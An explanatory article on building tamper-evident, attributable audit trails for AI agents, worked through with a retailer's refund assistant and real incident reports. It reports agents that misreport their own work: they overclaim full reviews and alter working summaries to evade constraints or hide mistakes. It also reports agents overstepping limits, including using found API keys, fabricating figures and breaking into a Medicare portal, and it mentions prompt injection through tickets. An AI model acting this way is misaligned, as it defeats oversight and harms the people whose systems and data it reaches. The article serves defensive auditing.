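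Gaps in a record of actions are hard to fill afterwards. Researchers tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an investigator can later work out which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent's name, it attributed 21.5–24.5% correctly, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods tested. Even perfect attribution of the text would not show who approved a refund if nobody recorded the approval.

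### What logs and traces can't show

Each service that the assistant uses can keep a log of events, with the time, account, action, resource and result of each. Many systems also keep traces. When one piece of software calls another, it passes along a trace identifier, and each step records which step called it. Engineers use traces to find out, for example, which of a dozen services made a web page slow. Traces may not reliably show which actions belonged to which ticket, because they link each step to the one that caused it, and the authority for an action doesn't always come from the step that caused it.

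In June 2026, Mishra and Sharad proved in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs and traces cannot in general show which grant of authority an action belonged to. They illustrate the proof with six events. The same problem can arise with refunds.

Suppose the customer writes twice about order 7731, so the retailer has tickets 512 and 513. Worker 27 hands over ticket 512 and worker 31 hands over ticket 513. The planner handles both at once through the shared standing account.

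| Event | Logged action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read ticket 512 | A |
| 2 | Read ticket 513 | B |
| 3 | Read order 7731 | A |
| 4 | Read order 7731 | B |
| 5 | Refund $84 on order 7731 | B |
| 6 | Email the customer | A |

An investigator who follows the traces will conclude that worker 27's grant covered events 1, 3 and 6, and that worker 31's covered events 2, 4 and 5. Worker 31 therefore authorised the refund.

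But the planner may have been waiting to confirm the price for ticket 512 when event 4 returned it. The planner then paid that ticket's refund, and the payment joined trace B because event 4 triggered it. In this version, worker 27 authorised events 1, 3 and 5, and the email answered ticket 513. The logs and traces are the same in both versions. If ticket 513 was only about delivery, an investigator who trusts the traces will hold worker 31 responsible for a payment that worker 27 authorised.

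The general proof has four steps:

1. Take any two or more events, with their logged details and the causal links between them, and assume that none of this identifies the grant.
2. Divide the events between two grants in one way, and then in a different way.
3. The logs and traces are identical in both cases, because nothing in them depends on the division.
4. Any method that uses only the logs and traces must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong at least once.

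There are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide six events between two grants so that each grant has at least one event. Common sense rules out many of these, such as any that puts the reading of ticket 512 under worker 31's grant.

Mishra and Sharad's example contains a small mistake. They compare grouping six events in Drive, Slack and Confluence by trace with grouping them by tool, but the two groupings are the same, because every event in one trace uses Drive and no event in the other does. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on the example.

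The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption in step 1, and real logs often contain clues. If the two tickets had concerned different orders, the order numbers would have distinguished them. Tokens that name the worker would show who authorised the refund here, but not which ticket it was for if one worker had handed over both tickets. The clues become less reliable as an agent handles more jobs at once.

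### Delegation identifiers

Software has to record the grant when the action happens, because nobody can reliably work it out afterwards. Mishra and Sharad assign this to a gateway between the agents and their tools, where the retailer's enforcement point already sits.

The gateway issues a delegation identifier, a label for one grant of authority, and attaches it to every action under that grant. It links the label to an authenticated person and a time of issue. If agents could supply their own labels, a compromised agent could record its payments under someone else's grant.

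When the planner hands work to the lookup sub-agent, the sub-agent's grant gets its own identifier and a link to the planner's grant. An investigator can follow these links up from any action to the person who started the job, or down from that person's grant to everything agents did under it. The payment service can use the same links to count refunds against the original grant.

A session number is a poor substitute for a delegation identifier because one job can produce several sessions when agents run on different systems or restart after a failure. A plain session number also doesn't link a sub-agent's work to its parent's. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, can carry a delegation identifier as an extra field, but it doesn't define who may issue one or how child grants relate to parent grants.

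The gateway also translates each tool's terms into a shared vocabulary. One service may log an "update" and another a "commit", and the gateway records both as `write`. Mishra and Sharad start with four verbs (read, write, share and invoke) and let organisations add others, such as `pay`, which the retailer would probably want.

If a call arrives with no grant, the gateway records its authority as unknown. If the gateway left that field empty, an investigator couldn't tell a call nobody had authorised from a logging fault.

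### A complete record of the $84 refund

The enforcement point could write this entry for the corrected refund:

```json
{
  "event_id": "evt-90417",
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:02:41Z",
  "delegation_id": "del-512",
  "delegation_parent_id": null,
  "principal": "support-worker-27",
  "agent": { "id": "refund-planner", "instance": "run-3381" },
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "action": "pay",
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "7731" },
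  "arguments": { "order_id": "7731", "amount_usd": 84 },
  "evidence": { "price_paid_usd": 84, "source": "orders-database" },
  "policy": { "rule": "refund-512", "version": 2, "decision": "allow" },
  "approval": "not_required",
  "retry_of": "evt-90416",
  "outcome": "success",
  "result": { "refund_id": "rf-20718" },
  "token_id": "b7e1-512-01",
  "trace_id": "B"
}
```

Mishra and Sharad require only seven of these details: the time, the event's number, the delegation identifier, the person, the agent, the tool and the kind of action. They deliberately leave the contents of prompts and messages out of their format. The record here also includes the arguments, the price and the rule because the retailer needs them to check its own rules.

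The parent field is empty because worker 27 gave this grant directly to the planner. The sub-agent's read of the order would have its own identifier, such as `del-512-lookup`, with `del-512` as its parent. For a job that no user starts, the principal is the agent's owner.

The enforcement point should log the decision before the call runs and add the outcome to the same entry afterwards. If the system crashes in between, the outcome stays "unknown", so staff know to check with the payment service whether the money went out before anyone tries again.

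### The simulation and its limits

Both authors work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for analysing logs, so their employer would benefit if companies logged more. They tested the alternatives to delegation identifiers in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. They ran each of three kinds of job 3,000 times: an agent reading from several tools in parallel, agents handing work to one another, and an agent failing and retrying.

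The table gives the median share of a grant's actions that each method found, then the median number of groupings that still fitted the data.

| Method | Parallel reading | Several agents | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match by trace | 6%; 1 | 100%; 1 | 4%; 1 |
| Match by time window | 100%; 169 | 100%; 10,856 | 100%; 130 |
| Combine traces, time, user, agent and tool | 100%; 1,543 | 100%; 107,718 | 100%; 1,107 |
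| Delegation identifier, for calls through the gateway | 100%; 1 | 100%; 1 | 100%; 1 |

Traces gave a single answer that was usually wrong, because the actions under a typical grant were split across 35 unconnected pieces in the parallel jobs and 55 in the jobs with retries. Traces worked well for jobs with several agents only because the simulation happened to give each of those jobs a single connected trace. Time windows found every action under a typical grant, but for the worst 5% of grants they found at most 79% of the actions in the parallel jobs and 68% in the jobs with retries.

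The 100% scores for time windows and the combined method account only for the actions a method missed, not those it wrongly included from other grants, so an investigator who put the whole day's log in one group would also score 100%. The number of possible groupings is a better indicator of problems. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which method produced some of these numbers, so those numbers are best read as rough magnitudes.

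The perfect scores for delegation identifiers are built into the test, because the gateway that attaches the identifiers also supplies the correct answers. The scores also cover only calls that pass through the gateway, an assumed 80% of calls in the simulation. The other 20% would have no reliable record of the grant. The simulation is good evidence that guesswork fails when jobs overlap, but not that a real company would get complete records.

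The overhead appears small. In a separate test with real tool calls, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each event, or about 247 megabytes for a million calls, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Questions that took 6 to 14 steps of matching and translation to answer without the identifiers took 1 to 3 with them.

An insider could still try to hide by splitting one job across many grants, such as ten that each allow reading one sensitive file and an eleventh that allows sending the results out. Each grant looks harmless on its own, but all eleven trace back to the same person, so an investigator should search by person as well as by grant.

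Actions are hardest to trace across organisations. If the courier's agent passes the retailer's request to another company's agent, no standard ensures that the three companies' logs refer to one another or even use compatible formats, according to *AI Identity*. The retailer could send its delegation identifier with each request and ask the courier to log it, but this requires a private agreement.

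### Blocked attempts, approvals and what the agent read

A list of only successful actions can mislead. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. Before sending it, the agent had tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked, and had then changed the text and obtained a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent was doing ordinary work or trying to get around the rule. In the refund case, a blocked call for $840 followed by one for $84 looks like a misplaced decimal point. Blocked calls for $840, $600, $300 and $100 before the $84 would look more like an agent searching for the limit.

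The entry for a blocked call needs the same fields as the entry for a successful one, plus the reason for the refusal. In *SARC*, a design for checking agents against rules as they run, Besanson (2026) asks for an auditor to be able to determine which rules applied to each recorded action, where the system checked them, what the result was and how the system responded. The entry also needs the rule's version number, because a rule such as a refund limit may have changed since the action.

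The record of an approval should contain the approver, the time, the exact call and the facts shown on the approval screen. Otherwise an auditor can tell that a worker clicked "allow" but not whether the screen showed the right price. Requests that time out should be recorded too. An auditor who finds no approval needs to know whether nobody asked for one or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, though they regard the problem as unsolved.

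The most useful content to keep is the model's input, meaning its standing instructions, the ticket and the tool results, along with the model's version. The retailer can use these records to test what caused an action. To find out whether the planted sentence in ticket 512 led to the $2,000 call, for example, it can run the same model on the same material 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it, using simulated tools so that no money moves. If the model makes the call 60 times with the sentence and never without it, the sentence is almost certainly the cause.

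### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Reading the reasoning that many models write before they act is faster than rerunning the agent, but it gives weaker evidence of what caused an action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of work on recording what agents do. The software that runs an agent can directly log which call produced which result, but whether a sentence caused a call is an inference that somebody has to test. The agent's own statements about its reasons are the weakest evidence because they are more text from the model, not an observation of the computation behind its choice.

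A model's account of its reasoning can differ greatly from how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which researchers added a suggested answer to a question. The models usually adopted the suggestion and would often have answered differently without it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a memorised table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

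The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. But a model's reasoning can also omit what shaped its answer when no hint was planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a user who asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and its reasoning gave no sign that it was overriding the request.

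The planted sentence may therefore have affected the retailer's planner even if the planner's written reasoning doesn't mention it. The reasoning is still worth keeping as a source of leads. If the planner wrote "the ticket also asks for a refund on order 4410", an investigator could check the ticket for that request. Barez and colleagues also favour continuing to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, as long as nobody treats it as a sufficient explanation.

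Agents' reports of their own actions are also unreliable, even though the agents have access to the facts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, long but feasible file-review tasks and asked them to report the scope of their reviews. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had read even one line unique to it. The agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs its report misleadingly claimed a complete review or omitted the gap.

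Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Requiring agents to use sub-agents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

A refund involves much less reading than these tasks, so the planner's reports may well be more accurate. But Smyth and colleagues could measure the problem only because they could compare the reports with the agents' tool calls. The retailer should make the same comparison, and build the summary that worker 27 sees ("$84 refunded, customer emailed") from the gateway's entries instead of having the planner write it.

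### What existing tools leave out

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that each group of tools covers only part of the trail. Monitoring tools record the steps of a run, security tools track where the values in a tool call came from, and citation checkers test whether a source supports a claim. Few systems do several of these at once. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the whole path from the evidence an agent read to the change it made. The descriptions of the monitoring tools also mention no protection against tampering.

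Logging in finer detail won't fill these gaps. Even a log of every word the model produced would not show which sentence in the ticket led to the refund. The survey advises recording each step and spending any remaining budget on the ability to rerun an agent and on people who judge whether evidence supports a claim.

The survey started from fifteen chosen works and followed their citations, and no second person independently checked how its authors classified each work. Tools outside that citation network may do better, but Aegis, the pre-call check described earlier, has the same kind of gap. Although it stores each call's full arguments, output and decision, Nian and colleagues, whose team includes Aegis's developers, acknowledge that it records the immediate caller and only part of the chain behind that caller.

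### What full content costs in privacy

The retailer cut the order service's reply to three fields so that the model would never see the customer's address. But if the audit log stores the order service's complete internal response, it will contain that address and those of other customers, and investigators and perhaps an outside log supplier can open it. Wang and colleagues warn that records of agents' work may contain passwords, confidential documents and long-term memories as well as personal data.

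A reasonable compromise is to keep the short entry for every call and store the full content separately, where fewer people can open it and it is deleted sooner. The short entry can include a hash of the ticket's text, so an investigator who later obtains the ticket can confirm it matches what the agent read. A hash can't recover a deleted ticket, and it gives little protection to short values such as phone numbers, because someone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

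An audit can establish less when the records leave out content. Checking the rule about the price paid takes only a few numbers, but checking "never reveal anything that could identify another customer" requires the text of the emails. Without that text, the rule can't be checked, just as a rule can't be checked when a field it depends on is missing. Nian and colleagues restrict their method to rules that software can check from fixed fields, and they haven't established which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit. The retailer therefore has to decide which rules justify keeping its customers' messages.

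Even the short entries are personal data. They show which tickets worker 27 handled, when, and how often the rules blocked the result. A manager could use this to rate the worker's performance. The retailer should tell its staff what the records are for and limit searches by name to investigations.

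## Keeping audit records safe and putting them to use

The entry for the $84 refund lists worker 27, the planner, the order and the amount. Anyone who can edit the audit database could change the amount, replace 27 with 31, or delete the entry. Nian and colleagues treat protection against such tampering as the foundation of the rest of an audit, because a detailed record that someone has edited can look just like a genuine one. Only two of the existing approaches they reviewed protected records in a way that would reveal tampering.

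### Four levels of protection

| Level | How the store works | What an insider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Entries sit in an ordinary database table | Change or delete any entry without leaving a sign |
| 1: append-only | The store accepts new entries and refuses to delete or reorder old ones | Switch off the restriction, if they administer the store |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry includes a hash of the one before it | Change an entry and rebuild every later one |
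| 3: signed | The logging software signs entries, or batches of them, with a private key | Forge entries, if they get hold of the key |

An append-only store is designed to prevent changes, while a hash chain only makes them detectable. The retailer can use both by keeping a hash-chained log in an append-only store.

Real chains use functions such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 64-character code. A toy function shows the same effect with arithmetic a reader can check. Each entry's hash is the remainder when 7 times the previous entry's hash, plus the refund in dollars, is divided by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

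| Record | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 on order 4410 | 0 × 7 + 2,000 = 2,000 | 60 |
| 2 | $84 on order 7731 | 60 × 7 + 84 = 504 | 19 |
| 3 | $35 on order 6120 | 19 × 7 + 35 = 168 | 71 |

Suppose an employee who arranged the $2,000 payment changes record 1 to $20. The altered record hashes to 20, but the stored hash is 60, so a routine check fails. If the employee changes the stored hash to 20 as well, the check fails at record 2, because its stored hash of 19 was computed from 60. Computed from 20, it should be 30. To pass the check, the employee has to rewrite all three hashes as 20, 30 and 51.

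After that the chain is consistent again, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. The retailer therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the employee can't reach. If it emails the hash to its accountants every evening, they have 71 on file, and a chain that ends in 51 can't be the original. The copy also reveals missing entries. Deleting record 3 leaves a valid chain of two records, but it ends in 19 instead of 71.

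An employee who edits the log at noon, before the evening's email, escapes this check, so the copies should go out often.

The toy function has only 97 possible results, so it is easy to alter a record without changing its hash. Changing $2,000 to $60 still gives a hash of 60, and checking the chain wouldn't reveal the change. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches a given hash.

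The retailer can delete a ticket that contains personal data without breaking the hash chain if the chain covers only the short entries and each entry holds a hash of the ticket's text instead of the text itself.

Writing and checking tamper-evident records takes little extra computing. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call, including the time to write these records. Rechecking a million entries of about a kilobyte each should take an ordinary computer a few seconds.

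### What a signature can't prove

An outsider such as a bank can use a public key to check the entries in a signed log without trusting the retailer's database. But a retailer that holds its own private key can rewrite the log and sign the new version. If the retailer wants the log to count as evidence against its own interests, it has to give the signed hashes to someone else before any dispute begins.

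A signature shows only that an entry hasn't changed since the logging software signed it. If the gateway recorded worker 27 for a ticket that worker 31 handed over, the incorrect entry will still pass the signature check.

An intact chain and valid signatures can't reveal an action that never passed through the logging software. If one call in five bypasses the gateway, as Mishra and Sharad assumed, the log of the other four can still pass both checks.

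The retailer can look for such gaps by comparing its log with records kept outside its own systems. Suppose the bank's statement lists 412 refunds for one day, but the gateway logged only 411 successful refunds. Either one payment bypassed the gateway or the logging software failed, and the bank's reference number identifies the payment to investigate. The retailer can check emails the same way, using the mail provider's count of sent messages. For reads, the order database's own log may be the only record to compare against, so the retailer should keep it switched on even though it can't show which grant was used.

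### Keeping agents away from their own records

In September, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had altered the summaries it relied on to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. The company found 27 instances of this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes or misaligned behaviour. These summaries were working notes, not audit logs, but an agent with write access to its audit log could alter that log too.

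The enforcement point should therefore write the retailer's audit log, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The planner and the sub-agent should have no credentials for the log. Another account, which no agent can use, deletes entries when their retention period ends. The people who run the agents shouldn't control the log either, because they may have reason to hide a mistake.

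Agents can still influence a log they cannot access, because it records text from their tool calls. Suppose the log is a plain text file, and the planner sends an email whose subject contains a line break followed by text resembling an approval entry. A careless reader, or a program that reads the file line by line, may mistake it for a real approval. Storing each argument in its own field, as the refund entry does, prevents this. Logged text can also contain planted instructions, so any model that helps search the log should have no tools that change anything.

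The retailer must also decide what happens when logging fails. It makes sense to stop refunds until logging works again, because a payment without a record may be impossible to explain later. Ticket reads could probably continue, but order reads should stop too because they expose personal data.

### What the rules require

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, contains the most detailed official list of logging duties, and many private companies also use it. Its control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. Other controls in the same group cover which events to log, what each record contains, how long to keep it and who reviews it. These controls predate today's agents, but they apply to an agent's actions as they do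 to any other program's.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and support monitoring and oversight. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The high-risk class covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the refund assistant is probably outside it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so a company that runs such a system should check which date now applies.

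The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds guidance specific to agents. In its companion report on managing agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability third among ten principles, after least privilege and traceable identity. They define it as keeping an agent's decisions and actions open to reconstruction and checking by authorised people, both during a job and afterwards. They divide the work as follows:

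- The developer builds logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and the agent's reasoning, along with a way for users to inspect what the agent did for them.
- The organisation that deploys the agent protects the logs, makes tampering evident, and sets up monitoring and alerts.
- Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent with one another.

The retailer falls under all three if it built the refund assistant itself. If it bought the assistant, it should ask the seller before signing whether the logs can include the grant and the person behind it, because it may not be able to add those fields itself.

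Bengio and colleagues want developers to capture how retrieved information influenced a decision. A log can't show that influence, so the retailer would have to test for it by rerunning the agent.

They also report that regulators are converging on records that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct what happened. The passages they quote from the EU Act and China's guidance call for automatic or complete logs but don't mention tampering. Their examples of tamper evidence come from companies such as IBM and Alibaba. A company could therefore satisfy the quoted wording with an ordinary database table, which has the lowest of the four levels of protection.

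In its guidance on governing agents, OpenAI suggests an action ledger, a list of what the agent did that its user can read. With a ledger, support worker 27 could see that ticket 512 led to one refund and one email, even if they had not approved each step. The worker may well notice a strange refund before an auditor does, and can dispute an entry that wrongly names them.

Passing an automatic check against written rules doesn't prove that a company obeyed the law. Besanson, whose prototype software makes such checks, warns that passing one isn't a legal certification. If the retailer's rule allows something that consumer law forbids, its records could show full compliance with that rule even when the retailer broke the law.

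### Comparing granted access with used access

Audit records also help to narrow access before anything goes wrong. Each ticket has its own grant, but the software draws those grants from standing roles, which tend to stay as wide as they were on the first day. Once a month, the owner of the refund assistant can compare each role with what the agent used. The figures below are invented:

| Permission | Limit in the role | Used in November | Decision |
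|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: `read_ticket` | Any ticket | 6,180 tickets | Keep |
| Planner: `issue_refund` | $5,000 each | 2,940 refunds, the largest $412 | Lower the limit to $500 |
| Planner: `manage_orders` | Any order | Never | Remove |
| Sub-agent: `read_stock` | Any product | 310 times | Keep |

An unused permission, such as one for product recalls, may still be needed. Removing it is usually right anyway, because the enforcement point will record the next blocked attempt and the owner can restore the permission that day. If a recall can't wait a day, the owner can keep the permission, document the exception and set a review date.

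An agent may not need every permission it uses often. If it usually reads one order per ticket but read forty for each of eleven tickets, the owner should find out why before treating those reads as normal.

Companies often skip this step. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio explains that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made a new agent useful. Organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but in Nandakumara's experience they rarely follow through. Nandakumara advises companies that already run many agents to start with one that can reach critical data, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those, rather than wait for a complete list of agents. They still need a complete list eventually, because nobody reviews an agent that isn't listed.

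### Noticing when an agent reaches new kinds of data

An agent's access can grow between reviews when an MCP server adds a tool or somebody widens a role. The event format that Mishra and Sharad propose has optional labels that help to detect this without anyone reading the content of messages. Besides the action, an entry can give the class of resource (such as a document, ticket or credential), its sensitivity, and whether the action stayed inside the company. The retailer can then compare the kinds of access each agent has used with a list that its owner approved:

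```
approved:  read ticket, pay order, share message (external)
used:      read ticket, pay order, share message (external), read credential
new:       read credential
```

A refund planner has no reason to read credentials, so if it does, the enforcement point should block further credential reads until the owner has investigated. In one incident OpenAI disclosed in September, a model given a harmless request for a company's earnings figures searched for exposed API keys and used them without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. An alert on the first credential read would have come before any damage, provided that the read passed through software that logged it.

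The comparison should use the approved list, not last month's activity. If the software learns what is normal from recent behaviour, a credential read that went unnoticed in November becomes part of December's baseline.

Checking recorded actions can also limit harm while a job is still running. Besanson simulated a purchasing agent and compared several ways of enforcing rules. Checking totals after each action, and slowing the agent when it exceeded a soft limit, reduced overruns by 89.5% compared with checking rules only before each action. The task was artificial, and Besanson presents the result as evidence for where to put the check, not as a forecast for real purchasing departments.

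### Stopping an agent and its sub-agents

If a review or an alert shows that the planner has followed a planted instruction, the retailer has to cut off everything that acts on the planner's authority. The links between delegation identifiers make it possible to find those agents:

1. At the enforcement point, cancel the grant and every grant descended from it. For ticket 512, that means `del-512` and `del-512-lookup`.
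2. Have the authorization server stop issuing and renewing tokens under those grants.
3. Shut down the running agents, including sub-agents that would otherwise continue without the planner.
4. Search the log for any successful call after the time of cancellation.

The enforcement point can refuse calls at once, but services that check signed tokens themselves may accept an old token until it expires. The first step therefore matters even though the second sounds more final. A successful call in the fourth step means some route bypasses the enforcement point, and the retailer should close that route before restarting anything.

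The retailer also has to decide which grants to cancel. If a single ticket contained a planted instruction, cancelling one grant is enough. If someone has altered the planner's software, the retailer should cancel every grant the planner holds. If a support worker's login has been stolen, it should cancel every grant that began with that worker. Cancelling grants abruptly leaves some jobs half done, so staff need a list of tickets where the refund went out but the confirmation email didn't.

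Nandakumara recommends that the business leader who approved an agent's use answer for its results, and that the head of security control what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. The retailer can measure that speed in a practice run by timing from the decision to stop the planner to the last call any service accepted from it or its sub-agents.

### Tracing a misdirected refund

Suppose a customer complains that the $60 refund promised on ticket 640 never arrived. The payment service has no refund for her order, number 8120. The ticket came through a returns queue that the retailer hadn't yet moved to narrow grants. For that queue, the gateway recorded each call but didn't check the order number.

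The investigator starts with the grant for the ticket, `del-640`. A table called `lineage` lists each original grant together with its descendants, so one search can cover the planner and its sub-agent. The first query finds out what they touched:

```sql
SELECT time, agent, action, resource, outcome
FROM audit JOIN lineage USING (delegation_id)
WHERE root_id = 'del-640'
ORDER BY time;
```

| Time | Agent | Action | Resource | Outcome |
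|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Planner | read | ticket 640 | success |
| 10:14:31 | Lookup sub-agent | read | order 8102 | success |
| 10:14:40 | Planner | pay | order 8102 | success |
| 10:14:52 | Planner | share | email to the customer of order 8102 | success |

The money went to order 8102, whose number has two digits swapped. Neither agent ever opened the right order. The next query establishes which agent did what to the wrong one:

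```sql
SELECT agent, action, COUNT(*)
FROM audit JOIN lineage USING (delegation_id)
WHERE root_id = 'del-640' AND resource = 'order 8102'
GROUP BY agent, action;
```

The search returns one read by the sub-agent and one payment by the planner. The sub-agent read only the order that the planner asked for, so the investigator checks the planner's stored input from 10:14:31. It contains two order numbers, 8120 in the ticket's order field and 8102 in the customer's message. The planner used the number from the message. Nothing in the input suggests an attack.

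The last query covers whatever left the company:

```sql
SELECT time, agent, action, resource
FROM audit JOIN lineage USING (delegation_id)
WHERE root_id = 'del-640'
  AND direction = 'external' AND outcome = 'success';
```

It returns the payment and the email. The email's text, which the retailer stores separately, opens with the first customer's name and describes her broken lamp, so a stranger received her details. The retailer may get the $60 back but can't recall the email.

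All four actions happened under worker 27's grant, but that doesn't mean worker 27 made the mistake. Mishra and Sharad stress that their records attribute actions to a grant and don't establish intent. Worker 27 handed over the right ticket with the right order number in its field. The person who left the order limit switched off in that queue bears more responsibility, and the rule's version number shows which settings were in force at the time.

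The same fault may have affected other tickets. The investigator can check whether each refund from that queue went to the order in the ticket's field, then compare the total refunded with the bank's statement in case some payments aren't in the log.

### How many organisations can do this

Few organisations seem able to investigate all their agents in this way. Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers and published the results in October 2026. Help Net Security reports that 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, while 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claimed visibility but did not say they could audit every action.

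The same respondents were giving agents more authority. Seventy percent let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Three in four had experienced at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without approval, and similar shares reported that one had accessed data it shouldn't have or taken an unapproved action.

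Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits when companies worry about agents reaching systems they shouldn't. The survey also records managers' beliefs about their own systems, which nobody checked. The true share that can audit everything is probably below 49%, because a manager can easily assume that a log full of entries, like the one for tickets 512 and 513, is complete.

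### The Medicare portal and the delay before disclosure

An investigation can begin only when somebody notices that something happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government didn't learn of it for almost three months. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. In Australian time, the dates were:

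| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
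| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives an 84-day delay before OpenAI's email, apparently because it counts from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

For the first 54 days, OpenAI had records of the run but hadn't found the breach in them. It found the breach during a review of past tests and training that it began after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It took another 29 days to tell the agency. OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company should have informed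 the people affected much sooner, even with partial information.

OpenAI's email shows that the company had kept a fairly detailed record. Almost three months after the event, its security team could report that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The team had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. That finding depends on the record, and the email doesn't establish whether the record covers everything the agent did or whether anyone at OpenAI could have altered it. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal, which is easier than confirming what the agent did with it.

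Even less is known about the agency's own records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Even a good log on the portal's side would have been of little help to investigators, because the agent got in without an account or password. The log could have recorded the requests and perhaps a network address, but not which principal made them.

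Searching old records for unknown misbehaviour is much harder than tracing a known refund. The three queries for ticket 640 worked because a customer's complaint gave the investigator a grant to start from. OpenAI had no such starting point, so it used its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review went back to November 2025, about eleven months. A company that kept its logs for only the EU Act's minimum of six months would have no logs from the first five months of that period.

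Other disclosures have taken longer. On 16 September, OpenAI published six more incidents, including one from October 2025 in which a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. Also on 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework that lets any employee flag an incident for investigation and possible publication, even before the company has fixed the behaviour. Senior safety staff at OpenAI still decide what to investigate, so outsiders still depend on the company's judgement.

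Part of the delay in Australia came from the way OpenAI reported the breach. Its email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. Services Australia's web page for such tips, *Report a cyber security system risk*, excludes cyber-attacks and directs people to a form run by the Australian Signals Directorate. Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable.

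The retailer can avoid both kinds of delay by agreeing in advance whom to call at the courier, the payment company and the privacy regulator, and by having somebody read its security inbox every day, including weekends. It should also send the first notice before the investigation ends. For ticket 640, it could write to both customers on the day it finds the payment, tell them what went to whom, and say that it is still checking the other refunds from that queue.
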